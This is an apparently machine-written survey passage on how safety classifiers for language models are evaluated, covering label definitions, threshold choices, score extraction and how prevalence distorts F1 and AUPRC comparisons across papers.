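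Authors also use different parts of the dataset. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses a test split of 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts, so 7.1% are unsafe. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) keeps only the prompts that people annotated and counts a prompt as harmful if it is toxic or a jailbreak. This also gives 362 unsafe prompts but only 2,491 safe ones, so 12.7% are unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues drew a sample of 270, and their reported scores imply that about a third were unsafe.

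Suppose a classifier catches 290 of the 362 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 125 of the 2,491 safe ones. Its F1 on these prompts is 0.75. If it also flags 45 of the other 2,230 safe prompts, its F1 on the full split is 0.71. Papers would report either figure as "F1 on ToxicChat".

### The same responses under five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much a result depends on the definition of "unsafe". It used five benchmarks that test whether chat models comply with harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a rule for calling a response unsafe.

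Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in the answers.

A model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed, compared with 0.099 when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

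ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97% of the responses to that test's prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated 12% of the same responses unsafe, and the other three scorers rated between 29% and 45% of them unsafe.

The models' ranking was stable at the top and bottom across the conditions that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models that had been deliberately modified so they could no longer refuse requests were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking varied much more, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

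Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but on privacy the correlation was only 0.29. Many disputed responses explained something harmful without giving usable steps, such as how someone could misuse surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only responses that give actionable detail.

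This study tested chat models, so its standard deviations and rankings don't transfer to safety classifiers. But the effect of the labelling rule does, because a scorer decides whether a response is unsafe, just as an annotator does when building a test set for classifiers. Suppose researchers used the responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts as such a test set. The JailbreakBench scorer labelled 12% of them unsafe, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled 97% unsafe. A classifier that exactly reproduced the JailbreakBench scorer's verdicts would have an F1 of 1.00 on that scorer's labels, but at most 0.22 on the ForbiddenQuestions scorer's labels. A classifier that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.21 on the JailbreakBench scorer's labels and 0.99 on the ForbiddenQuestions scorer's.

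Rankings of classifiers may be even more sensitive to what counts as unsafe than rankings of chat models. A stricter scorer raises the unsafe rate of every chat model, which can leave their order unchanged. Stricter labels raise the scores of classifiers that flag a lot and lower the scores of those that flag little, which can change their order.

### Changing only the reference labels

Such a reversal has occurred in another field. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studied programs that extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents. They scored the same predictions from two systems on 498 documents against the original labels and then against a revised version that adds many missing relations. They measured the gap between each system's F1 on relations within a sentence and its F1 on relations across sentences.

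With the original labels, the first system's gap was larger than the second's by 0.031 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.046), but with the revised labels it was smaller by 0.005 (interval −0.019 to 0.009). The order reversed although neither system's predictions had changed. The second interval includes zero, so the revised labels show close to a tie, and the firm result is only that the lead disappeared. Lu and colleagues registered their analysis plan, but this comparison was exploratory and used retrained copies that performed worse than the published systems.

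Their algebra applies to any classifier with fixed predictions. Let a be the number of items whose label changes from safe to unsafe, and hₐ the number of those that the classifier flags. Let r and hᵣ be the same for items that change from unsafe to safe. Then

TP′ = TP + hₐ − hᵣ

FP′ = FP − hₐ + hᵣ

FN′ = FN + (a − hₐ) − (r − hᵣ)

The classifier in the first section's example flagged 90 of 100 unsafe prompts and 45 of 900 safe ones. A more cautious classifier flagged 85 of the same unsafe prompts and 20 of the safe ones. Reviewers then decide that 40 of the safe prompts are unsafe after all. The first classifier had flagged 30 of these 40, and the more cautious one had flagged only 5.

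| Classifier | TP, FP, FN before | F1 before | TP, FP, FN after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 45, 10 | 0.766 | 120, 15, 20 | 0.873 |
| Cautious | 85, 20, 15 | 0.829 | 90, 15, 50 | 0.735 |

Relabelling 4% of the prompts moves the cautious classifier from 6 points ahead of the other classifier to 14 points behind it. Renaming a category does not change the scores as long as every item keeps its safe or unsafe label.

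Revisions of safety data can be much larger than 4%. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of classifiers for businesses, used a stronger model to recheck its training labels, and the model changed about 21% of them. A revision of that size in a test set could move a classifier's accuracy by up to 21 points in either direction. Only a lead of more than 42 points over another classifier would be certain to remain, although most smaller leads probably would too, because two classifiers usually agree on many of the relabelled items.

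Lu and colleagues made 57 checks on their own data, changing one feature of the evaluation in each, and 13 reversed a ranking. Only three of these reversals came from new labels. The other ten came from a new threshold rule, and all ten involved the same contrast between a fixed threshold and the one each system normally uses.

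## Scores and thresholds

Two papers can test the same classifier on the same prompts and still report very different F1 scores if they use different thresholds. Papers also differ in how they get a score from a language model before applying a threshold.

### From a model's output to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Inan and colleagues use the probability that Llama Guard's first output token is "unsafe" as the classifier's score.

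A model may also give some probability to other tokens, such as "The". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, remove these from the calculation by comparing only the two expected answers:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z is the logit of each answer. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a policy, and *ShieldGemma* gives a more general formula with two adjustable settings:

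score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of an answer, so exp(LL(Yes)) is the probability of "Yes". A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. A positive α does the same, most strongly when the model assigns low probability to both answers. Google's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the one Ding and colleagues use. The example below shows how other settings would change the scores of two prompts.

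| Prompt | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score with T = 1, α = 0 | Score with T = 2, α = 0 | Score with T = 1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt is classified as safe by the raw probability of "Yes" (0.08) but as unsafe by all three versions of the formula. Changing T while α is zero never changes the order of the prompts, so AUPRC and optimal F1 stay the same. Raising α can change the order, as it does here, so it can change both metrics. These differences are probably small for a model fine-tuned to begin with one of the two answers almost every time. They matter more for a general-purpose model that often begins with something else.

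ShieldGemma judges one policy at a time, and its overall score is the highest of the individual policy scores. A paper that uses fewer policies, or words them differently, gets different scores from the same weights.

Commercial services often return levels instead of probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) converts these to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Azure's levels from 0 to 7 become 0, 0.143, 0.286 and so on, and LakeraGuard's five levels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The spacing affects labels at a fixed threshold but not AUPRC. LakeraGuard's middle level, "likely", becomes exactly 0.5, so its label depends on whether the code tests for "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5".

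Some models return only text, without the scores needed to calculate AUPRC. Inan and colleagues report no AUPRC for GPT-4 for this reason, but Google's team obtained the log-probability of GPT-4's first token and reported an AUPRC of 0.847 on its own prompts. Whether a paper can report AUPRC for a model can therefore depend on what the provider's interface returned at the time.

A model that answers in text may also fail to give a label. When Inan and colleagues tested the base model Llama 2-7B on ToxicChat without fine-tuning, it produced only malformed answers, so they set its AUPRC to zero. The zero is a convention for recording this failure, since even a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.07 on ToxicChat.

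When a general-purpose model refuses to classify a text, Liu and colleagues count the refusal as a verdict of "harmful". Across their tests, GPT-4o refused 37% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 46%. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is unsafe, so each refusal there counts as a correct answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an F1 of 100. ToxicChat also contains safe prompts, and a refusal to classify one of those counts as a false alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 on ToxicChat is 43.7.

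### Rules for choosing a threshold

Most papers use a fixed threshold or choose one to maximise F1. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) also limits how many false alarms the threshold may cause.

| Rule | Data that determine the threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | none | 0.5, or the label the model generates |
| Tuned on validation data | separate labelled items | Ding and colleagues |
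| Tuned on test data | the same items that produce the reported result | optimal F1 in *ShieldGemma*; Azure's cut-off in Inan and colleagues |
| One threshold with a limit on FPR | pooled predictions for 16 test sets | Goehausen and Sousa |

A model that always generates the more probable of two answers uses a threshold of 0.5 on the two-answer score. Papers that use the generated label therefore apply this threshold, even if they never mention one.

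A threshold of 0.5 has no special justification unless the scores are calibrated and false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Tasawong and colleagues tested classifiers on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The F1 of ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 3-8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose further. They found the peak on the test data, so 0.1 may not be the best choice elsewhere, but 0.5 was too high for these two models on this data. Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model they prompted to act as a classifier, flagged too much at almost every threshold.

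One part of the benchmark has the same 600 prompts in every language, 349 of them harmful. The F1 and FPR below were apparently calculated at a threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | Language | F1 | AUPRC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | English | 44.8 | 83.1 | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Burmese | 8.2 | 74.0 | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | English | 84.1 | 93.9 | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Burmese | 69.2 | 85.7 | 10.8% |
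| Gemma-3-27B | English | 84.6 | 89.3 | 44.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Burmese | 78.3 | 84.6 | 70.5% |

ShieldGemma-2B caught about 105 of the 349 harmful prompts in English and about 15 in Burmese. Its AUPRC fell much less than its F1, which suggests that it gave Burmese prompts lower scores overall but still scored many harmful prompts above harmless ones. A threshold of zero would flag all 600 prompts and give an F1 of 73.6, so with the best threshold, ShieldGemma-2B's F1 would be at least 29 points higher in English and 65 points higher in Burmese. A classifier that flags everything would be useless in practice, and Gemma-3-27B comes fairly close to doing that in Burmese.

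A better threshold cannot separate items that have nearly the same score. Tasawong and colleagues had annotators mark some items as "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The researchers expected these items to score in the middle of the range, but the three models they examined mostly gave them scores near 0 or 1. An operator who used mid-range scores to pick out sensitive items for human review would miss most of them.

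### Tuning on the test data

On the same test set, a classifier's optimal F1 is never lower than its F1 at a threshold fixed beforehand. Part of this advantage is luck, because the same classifier can have different optimal thresholds on two small sets of prompts from the same source.

| Set | Scores of unsafe prompts | Scores of safe prompts | Best threshold | Optimal F1 | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the other set's best threshold |
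|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The average optimal F1 is 0.93, but it falls to 0.71 when each set is scored with the threshold tuned on the other. Each optimal threshold fits chance features of only six prompts, such as the one unsafe prompt in set A that scored 0.4. A user who deploys the classifier will have new prompts and no labels to tune on, so 0.71 is a better estimate of the F1 they will get. Medical researchers know of the same bias in studies that choose a diagnostic test's cut-off using the same patients they test it on.

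This kind of luck matters little with thousands of test items. But tuning also adapts the threshold to the test set's policy and its share of unsafe items, and a larger test set does not reduce that advantage. The advantage can be legitimate if the user will work under the same policy and can tune on similar data, but the comparison is unfair if only one classifier has it.

*ShieldGemma* has this problem in its comparison with WildGuard, because WildGuard returns only a label. On ToxicChat, ShieldGemma-9B's optimal F1 is 0.694 and WildGuard's ordinary F1 is 0.708, so no threshold would have put ShieldGemma-9B ahead, provided both figures come from the same prompts. On the OpenAI Moderation set, ShieldGemma-9B scores 0.821 against WildGuard's 0.721, but an unknown part of that lead comes from the choice of threshold.

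Authors can also tune a competitor's threshold. Inan and colleagues tried every threshold from 1 to 6 on Azure's severity scale and kept the one with the highest average precision for each dataset. That makes it harder to accuse them of handicapping Azure, but the resulting scores depend on thresholds that a customer would not have known to choose.

### Qwen3Guard's two modes

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tunes on the test data with only two settings. Strict mode counts the model's middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe, while loose mode counts it as safe.

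The modes work much like two thresholds. To create the middle label, the Qwen team split its training data into halves and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model flagged readily and another sparingly. The team used these models to classify the other half and labelled an item controversial if they classified it differently. The label therefore marks a band of items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and each mode places the cutoff on a different side of that band.

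The report gives these F1 scores for English prompts. The third column takes the better mode for each test set.

| Test set | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
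| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, three points above PolyGuard, the best of the other classifiers. Using only strict mode or only loose mode, Qwen3Guard-8B would average slightly less than PolyGuard, and so would the two smaller models. The 4B model averages 85.6 in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode, but its reported average is 89.3. The 0.6B model averages 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode, but its reported average is 88.1.

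The Qwen team disclosed this rule in a note under the table and underlined the scores that enter the average. There is also a reasonable argument for letting users switch modes, since ToxicChat and Aegis evidently apply different standards. A user who knew which policy applied could choose the right mode in advance. But the Qwen team chose the mode by looking at the test results, and PolyGuard had no second mode.

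Ding and colleagues list the two modes as separate systems, and their results show the same effect. On five sets of prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B has an average score of 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode, while another classifier, BingoGuard-8B, has an average of 84.4. Taking the better mode for each set would raise Qwen3Guard-8B's average to 85.7 and put it first.

The choice of mode matters less for responses. The smallest Qwen3Guard has a reported average of 82.0 on English responses, and it would average 81.6 in strict mode or 81.1 in loose mode. Both are higher than the 79.9 average of WildGuard, the best of the other classifiers compared.

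### One threshold for every test set

Goehausen and Sousa object to changing the threshold between test sets. They tested Gate, a commercial detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email). They pooled 12,111 items from 16 public test sets and divided them into five parts, then trained the detector on four parts and scored the fifth, rotating until every item had a score. They used these scores to choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%, and applied that threshold to every test set.

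| Threshold | F1 | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with FPR at most 1% | 97.4 | 99.6% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

About 73% of the items are attacks, judging by the chance-level F1 that Goehausen and Sousa report. The stricter threshold therefore avoided roughly 100 false alarms and missed roughly 310 more attacks. F1 is higher at the threshold of 0.5, but an operator may prefer the stricter threshold if too many false alarms would make users abandon the tool. Reporting both rows, or recall at a fixed low FPR, lets readers see the trade-off.

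Goehausen and Sousa also tuned a threshold for F1 separately in each of the five rounds, using part of the training data. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 on the held-out items stayed between 98.5 and 98.7. They describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, which is hard to reconcile with that range. F1 probably changes very little over a wide range of thresholds, so maximising it hardly determines which one to use.

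The paper is inconsistent about which data were used to choose its main threshold. One passage describes a search over the same held-out predictions used for the final results, while another attributes the threshold to separate validation data. If the first is right, the reported FPR of 1.0% is a limit imposed by the search, and the FPR on new data could be higher. The effect on F1 is probably tiny, since the search set only one threshold for 12,111 items.

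To compare Gate with other detectors, Goehausen and Sousa replaced the single threshold with one they adjusted on each test set until Gate's FPR matched the competitor's published FPR. Matching makes sense in principle, because it compares recall at the same false-alarm rate. But they used the same test items to adjust the threshold and to calculate the result, and they acknowledge that this "double-dipping" slightly overstates Gate's performance.

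The change was substantial on BIPIA, a set of 125 prompt-injection items, where Gate's F1 rose from 80.2 with the single threshold to 91.9 with the adjusted one. The best competing score was 88.0, so the adjustment put Gate ahead. When comparing Gate with the best competitor on each set, Goehausen and Sousa report an adjusted result only if it is higher than Gate's original one, which biases these extra results in Gate's favour.

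### The two sets of results for ShieldGemma-2B

ShieldGemma-2B appears to be a good classifier in Google's paper and an almost useless one in the GuardReasoner paper by Liu and colleagues. The larger ShieldGemma-9B scores similarly in both papers.

| Model | Test set | Optimal F1 in *ShieldGemma* | F1 in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | ToxicChat | 70.4 | 6.91 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | OpenAI Moderation | 81.2 | 13.89 |
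| ShieldGemma-9B | ToxicChat | 69.4 | 67.92 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | OpenAI Moderation | 82.1 | 78.58 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, ShieldGemma-2B almost never flagged a prompt. Its F1 of 5.83 on SimpleSafetyTests means it caught 3 of the 100 prompts, while the 9B model caught 85. At least four differences between the papers could have contributed.

The threshold is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between Google's results and those of Liu and colleagues. Google's team reports optimal F1, while Liu and colleagues probably used the model's ordinary yes-or-no answer. Tasawong and colleagues offer independent evidence that ShieldGemma-2B's scores are too low for a threshold of 0.5. In their English test, it missed about 70% of the harmful prompts despite an AUPRC of 83.1. But it still caught roughly 30%, ten times the rate Liu and colleagues found on SimpleSafetyTests. The prompts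 differ, so the threshold might explain the whole gap on one set and only part of it on another.

The instructions given to ShieldGemma may also have differed. Google's team ran the model separately for each type of harm. For the OpenAI Moderation set, the team replaced its own definitions with OpenAI's and presented each text as a model's response to an empty prompt, because the texts don't resemble user prompts. Liu and colleagues print the instructions they gave GPT-4o and other general-purpose models but none for ShieldGemma, saying only that they used the original code for the classifiers they compared. If they used the same instructions for both sizes of ShieldGemma, those instructions worked for the 9B model, but a smaller model may be more sensitive to wording.

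Another possible cause is how Liu and colleagues read ShieldGemma's output. Google's team strongly advises users to take only the scores of the "Yes" and "No" tokens and not to use ShieldGemma as a chatbot. If Liu and colleagues' code instead searched the generated text for a label, it could have missed answers in an unexpected form and treated those items as safe. This can't have happened every time, because ShieldGemma-2B had an F1 of 65.55 on the XSTest responses. Liu and colleagues don't describe how they parsed its answers or what threshold they used.

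Differences in data explain little of the gap between the two papers' scores. Google's team describes ToxicChat as having 10,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues used 2,853 prompts, apparently the ones that people annotated. Using only those prompts should have raised F1 rather than lowered it. On the OpenAI Moderation set, the gap is 67 points even though both papers used all 1,680 items.

The threshold probably accounts for much of the difference, but neither paper reports the results needed to show how much. Google's team gives no F1 at 0.5 and doesn't state which thresholds produced its optimal F1. Liu and colleagues give no AUPRC for ShieldGemma. Anyone could settle the matter by publishing the model's score for every item. If Liu and colleagues' scores gave an optimal F1 near 70 on ToxicChat, the threshold would be the main cause. If they gave one near 25, the cause would be the instructions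 or the code. Until then, a later paper can make ShieldGemma-2B look strong or very weak, depending on which figure it copies.

### Thresholds when the policy changes

A classifier that outputs a score should in principle suit several policies, since stricter platforms can set a lower threshold. Ding and colleagues tested this with FlexBench, a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses that annotators placed in five tiers of severity. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are divided equally among the low, moderate, high and extreme tiers. A strict policy counts everything above benign as unsafe, a moderate one counts the moderate tier and above, and a loose one counts only the high and extreme tiers.

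Ding and colleagues used validation data to tune a separate threshold under each policy for every open classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2%, from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, and WildGuard's fell by 25%, from 78.8 to 59.2. Ding and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold does not make a binary classifier adapt reliably.

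The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 usually falls when unsafe items become rarer. A classifier with a recall of 85% and an FPR of 20% under both policies would see its F1 fall from 83 to 69. Most of Qwen3Guard's drop on prompts could therefore have happened even if its error rates stayed the same. On responses, its F1 rose from 69.2 under the strict policy to 79.5 under the loose one, so the share of unsafe items can't explain all the changes in its F1.

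The tuning also seems to have failed in some cases. A classifier that flags every item has an F1 on FlexBench of 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. WildGuard has exactly these two scores on responses, and Llama Guard 3 has exactly 66.67 under the strict policy on both prompts and responses, so their tuned thresholds probably flagged every item in these cases. WildGuard's F1 on responses under the loose policy was 74.6. Its threshold for that policy would have given at least 56.8 under the moderate one, whatever its mix of errors, so the tuning missed a better threshold.

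Ding and colleagues' own classifier, FlexGuard, reasons before giving a risk score from 0 to 100. They trained it on scores that another language model had assigned using a written severity scale. With thresholds tuned as they were for the other models, its F1 on prompts fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. With thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, which come from the written scale and require no tuning, its F1 was 80.6 under the strict policy, 83.6 under the moderate one and 76.6 under the loose one. The results with these fixed thresholds are better evidence that training on degrees of severity helps, because the thresholds did not depend on labelled data from FlexBench.

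On older test sets with a single yes-or-no label, Ding and colleagues tuned FlexGuard's threshold where validation data existed and set it to 40 elsewhere. They used the other classifiers' ordinary verdicts. FlexGuard's average of 84.0 on prompts from these test sets therefore combines results from two threshold rules, while Qwen3Guard in loose mode had the same average using one rule.

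## Curves, fixed operating points and the share of unsafe items

A classifier can make errors at the same rates on two test sets and still get very different F1 scores, because precision depends on prevalence. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and f for the FPR. A share πR of all items is unsafe and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is safe but flagged anyway. Precision is therefore

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

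Adding the missed items, π(1 − R), gives

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f)

A program that flags everything has R = 1 and f = 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

The table below applies these formulas to a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The prevalence of each public test set comes from *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a 40-dataset benchmark from the European Commission's research centre.

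| Items | Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic with few unsafe requests | 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A balanced set | 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If 1% of a million requests were unsafe, this classifier would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 unsafe ones and raise 49,500 false alarms. Its F1 of 0.92 on a balanced set does not show how many false alarms to expect at this prevalence. Because F1 depends on prevalence, an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and one of 0.93 on BeaverTails could reflect equally good performance. Prevalence explains only part of the variation in published scores, however, because real classifiers also have different error rates on different sets.

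Comparing F1 scores directly across datasets can be misleading, because flagging every item earns a high F1 when most items are unsafe. In GuardBench, Llama Guard's F1 is 0.686 on BeaverTails and 0.561 on ToxicChat, but flagging everything would have earned 0.71 on BeaverTails and only 0.13 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard is still more useful on BeaverTails than a program that blocks every exchange, even though its F1 is lower.

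Two classifiers with the same F1 at one prevalence can also have different F1s at another. On a balanced set, a classifier with perfect recall and an FPR of 16.7% has an F1 of 0.92, the same as the classifier in the table. At a prevalence of 1%, its F1 is 0.11, while the table's classifier has 0.26. Readers can calculate F1 at any prevalence from recall and FPR, but not from a single F1 score.

### Test sets without safe items

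SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only unsafe items, though the HarmBench responses that other papers use include both safe and unsafe ones. In all, 19 of GuardBench's 40 datasets contain no safe items. On these datasets, F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall, so a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score.

This formula also makes weak results look better. Llama Guard caught 47.8% of the HarmBench prompts in GuardBench, a recall equivalent to an F1 of 64.7. Bassani and Sanchez avoid this by reporting recall for these datasets. They also warn that such datasets can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but provide little evidence of its general strengths.

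Bassani and Sanchez tested a version of Llama Guard that NVIDIA had fine-tuned under a strict policy. It caught all of SimpleSafetyTests, where the original caught 86%, and 68.4% of the HarmBench prompts, where the original caught 47.8%. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look unsafe, the strict version had the lower F1, 0.783 against 0.819. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that it is overcautious. Tests on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts alone would have shown a clear improvement and missed the lower F1 on XSTest.

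### How prevalence changes AUPRC

A random ranking spreads unsafe items evenly from top to bottom. Wherever the threshold falls, the share of flagged items that are unsafe is about π, so the chance level of AUPRC is also about π, though slightly higher in small samples. Baygin and colleagues calculated an expected average precision of 0.512 for random rankings of 100 positive and 100 negative items.

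They also simulated a classifier's scores and repeated each negative item 99 times, which lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing the distribution of scores in either class. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Chance-level average precision equals prevalence, so it fell from 0.5 to 0.01, and the classifier went from less than twice chance to about 35 times chance.

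Dividing by the chance level would not put AUPRC on a common scale, because prevalence can also change which classifier leads. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, compared 11 teams' programs for detecting early cancer in images of the oesophagus. About 12% of the images in the full test set were positive. The organisers also drew 1,000 samples with one positive image for every 100 negatives, which is closer to the ratio in routine check-ups. Team IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full set (0.822), but team UT had the highest median AUPRC across the samples (0.532). UT's lead was not secure, since it came first in only 58% of the samples.

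IMSY's precision at 90% recall was 32.0% on the full set, but its median on the resampled sets was 3.5%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the lower prevalence of positives in the resampled sets. A precision of 32.0% at the full set's prevalence implies a false positive rate (FPR) of about 27%, and the same FPR at one positive per 100 negatives gives a precision of 3.3%.

The change of leader is less obvious, because resampling barely affects how well each program separates the two classes. The reason lies in how the two areas weight false alarms. Set the threshold at the score of each unsafe item in turn, and let q be the share of all items flagged at that threshold. If no scores are tied, then

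ROC-AUC = 1 − mean of f

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (f / q)

where both means run over the unsafe items. The division by q is what gives mistakes near the top of the ranking their extra weight in AUPRC. As unsafe items become rarer, a high precision requires an ever smaller FPR, and AUPRC depends more and more on the few highest-scored items. UT's program was probably better there and IMSY's better further down.

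### Which summary to report

The usual argument for AUPRC is that ROC curves can make a classifier look too good when negatives far outnumber positives. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, cite earlier work for this point. In the simulation by Baygin and colleagues, for example, ROC-AUC is 0.866 at both prevalences, although most flags would be wrong at the lower one. AUPRC also requires no threshold, which suits a developer whose customers will choose their own. OpenAI's moderation paper and the Llama Guard paper both lead with AUPRC.

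Bassani and Sanchez rejected AUPRC for GuardBench because, they write, it overemphasises precision at the expense of recall and so hides important details of performance. Like Kang and colleagues, they also wanted metrics that work for closed models, though they tested no such models.

Their first objection is partly right. AUPRC does account for recall, since it covers every level of it, but it doesn't show how many unsafe items a classifier catches at the threshold it uses, as the results for OpenAI's service on the Aegis test made clear. F1 alone doesn't show this either. Bassani and Sanchez give no example in which AUPRC misled them, and their tables contain no FPR for the datasets that have safe items.

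Jaspers and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by McDermott and colleagues for the conclusion that neither ROC-AUC nor AUPRC is always preferable when classes are imbalanced, and that the choice depends on the decision the scores will support. The formulas above are consistent with this. An operator who will block only the highest-scored requests should care most about errors at the top of the ranking, while one who sends a fifth of all traffic to a lightweight second check has less reason to focus on them.

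Another option is to report recall at a fixed low FPR, such as 1%. The evaluator raises the threshold until at most 1% of safe items are flagged, then measures the share of unsafe items still flagged. Chegini and colleagues argue that this matches what operators need, since a classifier that blocks 10% of harmless requests would drive users away. They cite research on privacy attacks that try to identify a model's training data. Some of these attacks have good average accuracy but identify none of the training data when false positives must be rare.

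Recall at a fixed FPR, like ROC-AUC, does not change with prevalence alone. This helps comparisons, but the measure leaves out what share of an operator's alarms would be false. With a recall of 40% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 98% on a balanced set and 29% at a prevalence of 1%. Jaspers and colleagues ranked teams by precision at 90% recall and a stated prevalence, which does reflect the burden of false alarms. Both measures require choosing an operating point, and the chosen point won't suit every service.

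### Reasoning and the lowest false positive rates

Chegini and colleagues at Apple compared how classifiers perform when they write out their reasoning before the verdict and when they answer directly. Liu and colleagues had reported strong F1 scores for GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons in this way. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data, rather than testing GuardReasoner itself, and evaluated the result on nine sets: prompts from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and WildGuardTest, and responses from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest.

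The score came from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the verdict position, which follows the model's reasoning in the reasoning condition. The averages below are weighted by dataset size.

| Measure | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
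| Recall at 3% FPR | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost four points but cut recall at a 1% false positive rate by about two thirds. This recall fell on all nine sets, while accuracy rose on six. At the default threshold, the reasoning model flagged 15.3% of safe items, so its accuracy was measured at an operating point that many services could not use.

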